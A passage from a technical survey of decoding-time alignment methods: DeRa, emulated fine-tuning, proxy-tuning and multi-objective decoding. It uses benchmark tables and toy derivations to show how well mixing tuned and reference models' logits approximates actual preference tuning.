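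Across the 15 pairs with λ between 0 and 1, DeRaDiff's score differed from that of the retrained model by 0.00036 on average. This is about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014, around a mean of 0.23. As λ rose above 1, the approximation held at first, but then the images degraded. The theorem behind the method covers only interpolation, because above 1 the mixture can have a negative variance, which makes it an invalid distribution. In language models, softmax turns any logits into valid probabilities, so an invalid distribution can't reveal that λ is too large.

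### When extrapolation outperforms training

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report results that allow a direct check of λ = 2 on a larger language model. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the preference dataset UltraFeedback and evaluated it on the benchmark Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses. The reference model had a win rate of 8.3%, and the model tuned at β = 0.01 had 45.5%. With these two models, DeRa at λ = 2 should approximate tuning at β = 0.005. DeRa reached 58.0%, whereas a DPO run at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate reached 46.7%.

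DeRa correctly predicted that a smaller β would help, but it overestimated the gain roughly tenfold, possibly because the DPO runs lasted only one pass through the data. If a run ends well short of the optimum, the choice of β may have little effect on the result, while λ = 2 doubles the change the run made. A developer using DeRa to choose β would be misled about the size of the gain, but one who wanted the best responses would use DeRa itself to generate them.

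The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates linearly from the logits of two checkpoints in one run to predict a later checkpoint. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, the prediction scored 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for the checkpoint actually trained. The paper takes this as confirmation that logits change linearly during training. Extrapolation did improve accuracy, but the 1.9-point gap means that it did not reproduce the trained model.

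Other work suggests extrapolating only slightly or only at some positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extrapolates only where reinforcement learning had made a token much less likely. For three models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, this scored higher than the tuned versions on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. One variant used a λ of just 1.1.

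*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) varies the step size λ when a model learns from an extrapolated version of a tuned one. Training improved steadily for λ from 0.75 to 1.35. At larger values, the version that extrapolates token probabilities lost the tuned model's formatting and did worse than plain imitation (λ = 1).

### Choosing a strength for a chat model

Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to look for a better β for Zephyr-7B, a public chat model that its developers had tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversational questions. The score was about at its maximum at λ = 1 and nearly as high at 0.5. They guessed that the weaker setting would preserve more of the reference model's mathematical ability, which preference tuning often damages, and retrained the model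 at β = 0.2 to test this.

The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reference model solved 36.5%, the original tuned model 12.7%, and the retrained model 30.0%. The setting chosen with DeRa therefore recovered most of the lost mathematical ability while lowering the conversational score only slightly. The evidence for DeRa is best for choosing the next training run, which needs only an approximate ranking of strengths. However, this result comes from only one retrained model, and DeRa predicted only the conversational score.

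Their last experiment shows that large strengths can degrade text. They tuned a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as natural prose, using a reward model that penalized added content, and varied the strength λ from 0.011 to 10. In the example they give, the output included arguments that were not on the list at the lowest strength, and was faithful and readable at λ = 2. At λ = 5, the model copied the arguments verbatim and inserted incoherent fragments.

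These two failures probably have different causes. Copying is a safe way to avoid adding content, so a model actually trained with a very small β might also learn to do it. Stray fragments earn no obvious reward and look more like a product of extrapolation. Separating the two effects would require a model retrained at β = 0.02.

### Distilling the mixture into one model

Developers can avoid running two models by training a single model to imitate the mixture. In *Flexible Realignment*, Zhu and colleagues train the reference model to minimize the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and DeRa's.

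Their reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The tuned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers had trained from the reference model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Distillation took only 200 steps with 16 examples each. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME problems and on the MATH-500 benchmark, and the average reduction in response length.

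| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4 |
| Tuned (DeepScaleR) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5 |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 47.8 |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8 |
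| Distilled twice, λ = 2 each time | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 54.6 |
| Distilled three times, λ = 2 each time | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60.5 |

The tuned model is more accurate than its reference and gives shorter responses, and λ amplifies both differences. Above λ = 1.5, responses kept getting shorter but accuracy fell. The advantage of λ = 1.5 over the tuned model is uncertain, since it gave 9 more correct answers in 240 attempts on AIME 2024.

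Zhu and colleagues claim that the 54.6% reduction comes without any loss of performance. That is roughly true compared with the reference model, which got two more answers right on AIME 2024, but not compared with the tuned model, which got twenty more.

If the distillation were perfect, each run at λ = 2 would double the log-ratio left by the one before, so three runs would equal a single run at λ = 8. Accuracy after three runs should then have been at least close to that of the single run at λ = 10, but on AIME 2024 it was about half as high. The distilled models evidently differ from the mixtures they imitate, and repeating the distillation seems to compound the errors.

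### A trained layer as the strength control

Distillation fixes λ during training. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, keep λ adjustable within one model. They copy the lowest layer of the network, insert the copy in front of the original layers and set its output weights to zero, so it initially passes its input through unchanged. They train only this layer with DPO. During generation, the model processes the text once with the added layer and once without it, and mixes the two sets of logits with weight λ.

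For Llama-3.1-8B, the layer accounts for about 2% of the parameters, so this takes much less memory than loading two models, although the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens double. It saves little computation, because each token still passes through the other layers twice.

At λ = 1, the added layer worked about as well as full DPO on most measures. Results for Qwen2.5-7B at other strengths show why one might want to adjust it:

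| λ | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

No single strength is best for everything. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the decline in the second turn to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Training the reference model further on longer conversations reduced the decline, which supports their explanation. The added layer may also contribute to the decline. *Flexible Realignment* reports that DeRa, with a fully tuned model in place of the layer, scored 8.28 in the second turn at λ = 2. A developer can also lower λ partway through a conversation. Using λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score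 from 5.58 to 7.71.

A gradual change in λ can change the model's behavior abruptly. In *Flexible Realignment*, Zhu and colleagues trained such a layer on short solutions, so that λ would move a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model between long and short reasoning. On AIME 2024, the average response went from 10,576 tokens at λ = 0 to 8,718 at 0.5, then dropped to 712 at 0.75, and accuracy fell from 43% to 11% over that last step. The logits change smoothly with λ, but a few early tokens probably determine whether the model starts a long chain of reasoning.

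## Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning: applying a small model's tuning to a large one

DeRa needs a tuned version of the model whose output it adjusts. Often a developer has only a small tuned model, because tuning a large one costs too much or because its owner keeps the weights private. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are two names for the same way round this. They take the log-ratio from a small tuned model and its reference and add it to the logits of a large reference model:

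new logits = large reference logits + λ · (small tuned logits − small reference logits)

The method requires no training of the large model, only access to its logits. At λ = 1, the same sum can also be written as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the two reference models' logits. Viewed this way, the method gives a small tuned model the benefit of larger-scale pretraining.

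### Origins in detoxification

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the rule in *DExperts* to stop the language model GPT-2 from writing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each decoding step, they took the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's, doubled the result, and added it to the logits of an unmodified GPT-2 Large.

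When GPT-2 Large continued each harmless prompt 25 times, it wrote something toxic at least once for 52% of prompts. The correction cut this to 13% with an expert and anti-expert of the same size as GPT-2 Large, and to 12% with the smallest pair. Sampling directly from the large expert gave 46%, so the contrast between the two models reduced toxicity far more than training on clean text did. The correction also made the text somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, measured with a larger model and higher for less natural text, rose from 25 to 32 with the large pair and to 38 with the small one.

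This method controlled one attribute of the text and did not yet imitate a tuning run. The anti-expert was specially trained to produce undesirable text, and Liu, Sap and colleagues chose λ = 2 based on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. If the anti-expert is instead the model from which the expert was tuned, the difference becomes the log-ratio of the earlier sections. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) took that step at about the same time.

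### Why the transfer is inexact

Mitchell and colleagues justify the rule with the implicit reward. Suppose the small tuned model is the exact RLHF optimum for a reward r and a coefficient β. Its log-ratio for a complete response is then r/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If we multiply the large reference model's probability for each complete response by the exponential of this log-ratio and normalize once, the constant cancels and the result is

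π_large(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_large(x)

This is the large model's own RLHF optimum. The transfer is therefore exact over whole responses, because a response's reward does not depend on which model wrote it.

Nobody can compute Z_large(x), so Mitchell and colleagues normalize at every token and call the result an approximation. Soft values show what it costs. The small model's log-ratio for a token v after a partial response s is V_small(sv) − V_small(s), where V_small is the soft value computed from the small reference model's continuations. The large model's optimum needs V_large(sv) − V_large(s), computed from the large model's continuations. Apart from terms that are the same for every candidate, the error in the logit of v is therefore

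V_small(sv) − V_large(sv)

The decoder gives the right probabilities only where this error is the same for every candidate token. The error is zero at the final token, since a finished response has a soft value of r/β under both models. At every earlier token, the offset reflects how well the small model would have continued the response, and the large model may continue it quite differently. The decoder can therefore be wrong at λ = 1 even if the small model is perfectly tuned, whereas it was exact there with a single pair of models.

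The two-token example shows this, with a uniform small reference model and the same rewards as in the example of doubling the strength. The large reference model is also uniform over the first token, and over the second token after b, but after a it assigns 90% probability to another a.

| Response | exp(r/β) | Large reference | Large model's optimum | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.450 | 0.281 | 0.375 |
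| ab | 3 | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| ba | 2 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| bb | 2 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 |

As before, the small model's offset at the first token is zero, so the decoder starts with a with probability 0.5. The large model will probably follow a with another a, so the average weight after a is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 2 after b. Its optimum therefore starts with a with probability 1.2/3.2 = 0.375. After an a, the small model's ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 change the large model's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25 after renormalization, which matches the optimum exactly.

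With β = 1, the average reward is 0.40 for the large reference model, 0.48 for the decoder and 0.54 for the optimum, so the decoder achieves about three fifths of the possible gain. The importance weights described earlier would correct the decoder's error here too. Multiplying the last column by N(y), which is 0.6 for responses that begin with a and 1 for the others, and then normalizing gives the optimum.

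In this example the large model is worse than the small one at completing responses that begin with *a*, but in practice it will more often be better. A small model that usually gets long derivations wrong receives little reward for starting one, so tuning may teach it to avoid starting them. The offset would then make a large model less likely to start derivations that it could have completed correctly.

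### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues developed emulated fine-tuning (EFT) more to find out what a model learns at each stage of training than to save money. EFT can combine the pretraining of one size of model with the tuning of another. "Up-scaling" adds a small model's log-ratio to a large reference model, and "down-scaling" adds a large model's log-ratio to a small one.

The emulated fine-tuning experiments used three model families. For Llama-1, the reference models had 7 and 65 billion parameters and the tuned Vicuna models had 7 and 33 billion. The Llama-2 models had 7 and 70 billion, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. Only the Llama-2 chat models were tuned with RLHF. The other tuned models were trained on shared chatbot conversations by supervised learning. The prompts were 256 single-turn requests from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit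 forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and rated its helpfulness by estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it.

They scored each combination on a scale from 0 for the small tuned model to 1 for the large tuned one. Averaged over the families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. They conclude that factual knowledge comes mainly from the scale of pretraining, while helpfulness depends more on the scale of tuning. If so, a small model's offset will give a large model the conversational style of a chat assistant, but not all the helpfulness that tuning the large model would have produced.

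The factuality figure comes from a noisy measure. GPT-4 and crowdworkers judged whether each of 100 responses from a Falcon model contained any factual error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of them, and the crowdworkers agreed with its judgment only 61% of the time. The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, which suggests that the crowdworkers were less accurate, though GPT-4 was still wrong in a fair number of cases.

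### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues tested the same rule on standard benchmarks, which makes their results easier to compare with real tuning. They added the log-ratio of Llama-2-7B-chat to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 reference models, with λ = 1, and compared the results with Meta's chat models of the same sizes. Averaged over five evaluations, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion.

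The table gives the scores behind the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model and two shares calculated from them. The first share uses the proxy-tuning paper's measure, and the second measures progress from the small tuned model, as EFT does.

| Evaluation | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed from untuned 70B | Gap closed from tuned 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
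| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM, school mathematics (% correct) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | – |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | – |

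The 88% average overstates the method's benefit. An untuned model mostly fails to answer at all when given an instruction without examples, so almost any chat model closes most of the gap. The 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closes 76%, calculated the same way. For someone who already has that model, the relevant measure is how much of the remaining gap to the large tuned model the combination closes, which is less than a third for mathematics and multiple-choice truthfulness.

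These results also cast some doubt on the division of labour that Mitchell and colleagues propose. With the same Llama-2 models, proxy-tuning recovered more of the difference on open-ended instructions, which resemble their test of helpfulness, than on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The benchmarks differ too much for this to refute their finding, but it suggests that the pattern depends on how one measures factuality.

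On open-ended TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model, though its answers were slightly less often informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage knowledge that decoding-time methods leave intact. That would make proxy-tuning preferable for some purposes, but it also means that proxy-tuning does not reproduce the tuned model's behavior in this respect.

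Further experiments used models fine-tuned for single tasks. On trivia questions, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for the small tuned model and 63.1% for the large model tuned directly, so proxy-tuning recovered nearly all of the difference. On school mathematics, it scored 53.9%, compared with 40.6% and 67.9%, and recovered about half. The soft-value mismatch could be part of the reason. A trivia answer is only a few tokens long, so the two models' continuations have little room to differ, whereas a worked solution has many steps. But tuning a small model may also produce less mathematical skill to transfer, and these results don't show which explanation is right.

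The large model hardly helped with programming. The log-ratio came from Code Llama, a version of Llama-2 with extensive further training on code. In three of four comparisons, the large model combined with this log-ratio solved fewer problems than the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama alone. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that additional general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in this way.

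Proxy-tuning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's most likely token at between 13.5% and 24.6% of positions, depending on the benchmark, and most often near the beginning of a response. In mathematics, it raised the probability of the tokens that set up a calculation more than twice as much as that of the tokens giving its result. This fits the idea that tuning changes how a model approaches a task more than what it knows. Because changes are most frequent near the beginning, the offset has much of its effect on early tokens, where most of the response is still to come and the two models' soft values have the most room to differ.

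### Vocabulary, access to logits and strength

The small and large models can have different architectures, but they must share a vocabulary because the offset has one entry per token. If the large model has a single token for "sunshine" while the small one splits it into "sun" and "shine", the small model has no logit for "sunshine", and after "sun" the two models are no longer at comparable points in the text. Liu, Han and colleagues note that companies often publish their tokenizers even when they keep the weights secret, so an outsider could prepare a matching small model. For models with different vocabularies, they point to an existing technique for using one to guide the other, but they did not try it.

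The method also needs the large model's logits, or at least its probabilities. In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. Liu, Sap and colleagues used these to cut the share of prompts that led the smallest GPT-3 model to produce toxic text from 52% to 11%. By the time of the proxy-tuning experiments, the interface for GPT-3.5 returned only the top five and could not continue a partly written response, so Liu, Han and colleagues had to use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. They raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%, using a small model trained on news articles retrieved for the same questions.

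Applying the offset to only a few top tokens limits what tuning can change. When Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mathematics solutions that end with four hash symbols and the answer, the proxy-tuned models used this format in over 99.7% of responses, although an untuned model would almost never write it. An offset applied to the top five tokens could not have done this. Restricting the tokens can also be useful. In *DExperts*, the decoder keeps only tokens that are already plausible under the large model before it adds the offset, so the small models cannot promote nonsense. Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder version, which applies the large model's contribution only to tokens that are plausible under the small tuned model. The best of three settings lowered the number of factual errors per response from 0.300 to 0.289, but the other two raised it to about 0.35.

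If both models are to be tuned for the same reward and the same β, the derivation gives λ = 1. When Liu, Han and colleagues raised λ from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, the answers kept getting more truthful but were most informative at 0.4, probably because larger values made the model decline to answer more often. A value below 1 may also be sensible when the small model's soft values approximate the large model's poorly, since it shrinks the errors in the offset along with the useful part.

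### Cost and speculative decoding

Every token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones. Liu, Han and colleagues found that generation took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at 70 billion, where the small models account for a smaller share of the computation. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. In a pilot test, running them in parallel gave a speed similar to the tuned model's but required three graphics processors instead of one.

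Mitchell and colleagues save time with speculative decoding, a standard technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. Here the small tuned model drafts a block of tokens, and the two reference models each process the block in a single pass, which gives the decoder's exact distribution at every position. The decoder keeps the draft up to the first token it would not have drawn, replaces that token and starts a new block. The output is identical to that of ordinary decoding, and the speedup is large because the small tuned model and the full combination usually predict the same token.

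Speculative decoding with blocks of eight tokens raised the speed of emulating the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on the Reddit questions. This was faster than the directly tuned model, which generated 9.3 tokens per second with ordinary decoding but could also use speculative decoding.

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the preference tuning into the acceptance rule. In ordinary speculative sampling, the software accepts a drafted token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for it divided by the drafting model's, capped at 1. The output then follows the large model's distribution, so tuning the drafting model doesn't change it. The paper's method drafts with a small model tuned by DPO but divides by the token's probability under that model's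 reference model. When the software rejects a token, it draws another from a distribution designed to make up the difference between the accepted tokens' distribution and the intended one.

They claim to prove that this recovers the RLHF optimum, but the proof covers only a single token and assumes that the large reference probabilities, once multiplied by the small model's ratios, sum to 1. That sum is the normalizer n(s), which is rarely 1 when the ratios come from another model. In the two-token example, it is 0.6 after an *a*. The small tuned model drafts a second *a* 25% of the time, and the software always accepts it. The model drafts *b* the other 75% of the time, and the software accepts one in five of these and replaces the rest with *a*. A second *a* therefore has a probability of 0.85 instead of the correct 0.75, which the ordinary decoder gives.

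In Li and colleagues' experiments, a tuned model with half a billion parameters raised the score that a separate reward model gave Llama-3-8B from 5.63 to 6.14. Generating ten responses and keeping the best reached 6.37 but took over five times as long. They argue that their method approaches the optimum because it beat two public versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO and PPO, which scored 4.85 and 5.62. This is weak evidence, because neither version scored higher than the untuned model.

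In OPT, an older family of models, DPO lowered both small models' scores on the same reward, from 3.55 to 3.18 and from 3.59 to 3.45, yet using them for drafting raised the large models' scores. This gain is hard to explain as the transfer of an improvement, because the small models had not improved by that measure.

### Transferring reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes a lot of compute for large models. To approximate it with less, Xiao, Koo and colleagues apply the rule to models that answer questions about images in *ProxyThinker* (2025). They took three public reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added half of each one's log-ratio to the logits of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

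VL-Rethinker, one of the three, also exists in both larger sizes, so its results allow a direct comparison with training at those sizes. The table gives percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge.

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 32B | 74.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| Steered by VL-Rethinker-7B | 78.1 | 55.1 | 39.2 | 67.1 |
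| VL-Rethinker-32B | 78.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| Untuned 72B | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 68.0 |
| Steered by VL-Rethinker-7B | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 68.5 |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 68.8 |

Steering improved every mathematics score, but it recovered only a quarter to three fifths of the gain from training at 72 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues emphasize a case in which steering beat training. Steering with another small model, OpenVLThinker-7B, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's MathVision score to 40.8%, ahead of VL-Rethinker-32B by about 9 questions out of 3,040. This was the best result from three small models, and steering the 72-billion-parameter model with OpenVLThinker-7B lowered its score by 1.9 points.

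They count MMMU as a weakness of the method because no small model produced a clear gain there. The result is less of a failure if the method is judged as an approximation of training. Training itself gained less than a point at 72 billion parameters and lost about two at 32 billion, so there was no large gain to reproduce.

A smaller experiment suggests that the way a small model is tuned affects how much it helps a large one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on spatial questions in two ways, by imitation of correct answers and by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model scored higher on its own, at 61.0% against 58.4%. But when they used each to steer a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 62.7% alone, the large model scored 62.5% with the imitation-trained model and 66.3% with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

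A possible explanation from the theory is that the factors exp(r/β) that lead to the RLHF optimum are the same for every reference model, but the changes made by supervised training are not. Supervised training pulls all models towards the same answers, so the change depends on where each one started. Suppose an untuned small model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 on a question where the training data are evenly divided between "yes" and "no", and training corrects this to 0.5. The offset multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine. A large model that was already evenly divided has no such bias to correct, so adding the offset would make it say "yes" 90% of the time.

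### Fitting the offset to the large model

Supervised tasks show the same weakness more clearly. He, Huang and colleagues (*CPT*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six tasks, including trivia, common-sense questions and news classification, and used it to steer the 13B model. Plain proxy-tuning averaged 70.58%, no better than the small tuned model alone at 70.62%, while directly tuning the large model reached 76.49%.

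Their remedy is to train the small model the way it will be used at decoding time. During training, they add the difference between the large and small reference models' logits to the small model's output and compute the loss on the sum. The small model then learns to correct the large model's mistakes instead of its own. This raised the average to 72.99%, about two fifths of the way from the small tuned model's average to the large tuned model's.

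Training this way requires the large model's logits for every example, which is expensive if a company charges for each call. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, first query the large model on only about 1% of the examples, chosen to be as varied as possible. They use the results to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the large model's logits for other examples and estimates its own uncertainty. During training, they use these predictions and query the large model only when the uncertainty is high.

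They tested this on eleven classification and question-answering tasks. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two of the four model families.

| Method | Llama-2, 7B steering 13B | Qwen3, 8B steering 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 55.92 | 84.86 |
| Small model, fully fine-tuned | 85.33 | 90.81 |
| Plain proxy-tuning | 84.92 | 84.03 |
| Trained with the large model's logits | 86.41 | 91.76 |
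| Trained with predicted logits | 86.85 | 92.10 |
| Large model, fully fine-tuned | 88.58 | 92.56 |

The predicted logits worked as well as the real ones with less than 2% of the calls. Plain proxy-tuning did worse than the fully fine-tuned small model in all four families, and for Qwen3 it did slightly worse than the large model without proxy-tuning. The answers are short labels, so the soft-value mismatch can explain little of this poor performance. It seems more likely that the small model's corrections are wrong for a large model that makes different mistakes.

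Training against the large model could in principle remove the soft-value mismatch as well. If the small model were trained by reinforcement learning on responses generated by the combined models, its offset would come to reflect how the large model continues a response. In the two-token example, it would learn to lower the logit of a at the first token by 0.51 relative to that of b. Xie et al. and He et al. trained on fixed correct answers, so their results do not show whether this would work for preference tuning.

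In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) propose an offset that a developer can train once and reuse whenever a better reference model appears. They train a single network to output the offset directly, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the sum of this offset and the old reference model's log-probabilities. Generation then takes two models instead of three, and they report accuracy comparable to EFT's with less time and memory. The new model must still share the old one's vocabulary.

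They also prove that a small change in the reference model causes only a small change in the steered distribution. If the old and new reference models' next-token distributions differ by a KL divergence of at most ε, and the largest exponentiated offset is not too far above the average, then the two steered distributions differ by at most a multiple of √ε. This limits unexpected changes after a minor update. The bound is less useful after a major update, because a developer who switches to a much better model wants different responses. It also compares the new combination with the old one, rather than with a tuned version of the new model.

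## Multi-objective decoding and PoEM: combining tuned models to match a new reward

Proxy-tuning applies a single log-ratio to a different model. A developer who has several tuned versions of the same model can instead add their log-ratios, hoping to match a model trained on a mixture of their rewards. People want different balances between qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. If this works, the developer needs to train only one model per quality, rather than one for every balance someone might want.

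### The composition rule

Suppose n tuned models share the reference model π_ref, and each model π_k is the RLHF optimum for its own reward r_k and a common coefficient β. The developer wants the optimum for a weighted sum of these rewards:

r(x, y) = α₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + α_n · r_n(x, y)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so before normalization the new optimum gives each response the weight

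π_ref(y|x) · [exp(r₁(x, y)/β)]^α₁ · … · [exp(r_n(x, y)/β)]^α_n

The rearrangement behind DeRa replaces each bracket with Z_k(x) · π_k(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The factors of Z_k(x) are the same for every response and cancel, which leaves

π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^α₁ · … · [π_n(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^α_n / C(x)

In log space, the rule starts with the reference model's log-probability and adds each tuned model's log-ratio, weighted by α_k. DeRa is the case with a single tuned model. If the weights sum to 1, the reference model's term cancels, leaving a weighted average of the tuned models' log-probabilities, up to a constant.

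The derivation assumes that the tuned models share one reference model and one β, and that each is the exact optimum for its reward. If model k was tuned with its own coefficient β_k, multiplying its weight by β_k/β corrects for the difference. The exact-optimum assumption is harder to meet, and when it fails, the formula gives the optimum for the weighted sum of the models' implicit rewards rather than of the rewards used to tune them.

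Practical decoders apply the rule token by token, which introduces an error that becomes apparent when rewards conflict. In the toy model from the earlier examples, the reference is uniform, and the tuned model's exp(r₁/β) is 1 for aa, 3 for ab and 2 for the other responses. Suppose a second tuned model's reward swaps the values of aa and ab, and the developer wants the optimum for the sum of the two rewards.

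| Response | exp(r₁/β) | exp(r₂/β) | Product | Sequence-level target | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| ab | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| ba | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| bb | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.250 |

Each tuned model gives a and b even odds at the first token, because the good ending after a makes up for the bad one. But a different ending is good under each reward, so nothing that begins with a is good under both, and the target gives b a higher probability. The decoder stays at even odds because both log-ratios are zero at the first token. The error grows as the gap between the endings' values widens. If the two endings after a had values of 0.04 and 3.96 instead of 1 and 3, the target would start with a only 4% of the time, while the decoder would still do so half the time.

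### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) built multi-objective decoding (MOD) on this rule in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The user chooses weights that sum to 1, and at each step the decoder takes the token with the highest weighted average of the tuned models' logits. As in proxy-tuning, the models must share a vocabulary.

MOD also covers models tuned with penalties other than the KL divergence. Many such penalties have the form

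β · (average of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π_ref)

for some convex function f. Choosing f(u) = u · log u gives the KL divergence. At the optimum for reward r_k, the derivative of f satisfies

f′(π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r_k(x, y)/β − (a constant for the prompt)

For the KL divergence, f′(u) is log u + 1, so the left-hand side is again the log-ratio, plus 1. For other divergences, one takes the weighted sum of the f′ values, applies the inverse of f′ and multiplies by the reference probability.

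The prompt's constant is now inside the inverse function, so it no longer cancels. Shi and colleagues remove it by solving a different problem instead, which is to find the response with the highest reference probability among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that, for a certain threshold, the formula without the constant selects this response. Choosing its tokens greedily, one at a time, is a further approximation.

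The function f must also be a barrier, meaning that its slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability falls to zero, so that no tuned model rules out any response. Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with using no penalty through an example with two rewards and four responses. The first reward gives response 1 a score of 1 and response 2 a score of −1, and the second reward does the reverse. Both rewards give response 3 a score of 1/2 and response 4 a score of 0, so response 3 is best for an equal mixture of the rewards. Without a penalty, tuning produces one model that only writes response 1 and another that only writes response 2. Both models give responses 3 and 4 zero probability, so no way of combining the models can reliably identify response 3 as the better one. With a barrier, every response keeps some probability, which carries information about its reward.

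### Mixing logits or averaging weights

Averaging the tuned models' weights is an alternative to MOD that takes less compute, because only one model has to run. The two methods are identical if the models differ only in the final matrix that produces the logits. Otherwise, averaging isn't guaranteed to match MOD, because different weights can produce the same behavior.

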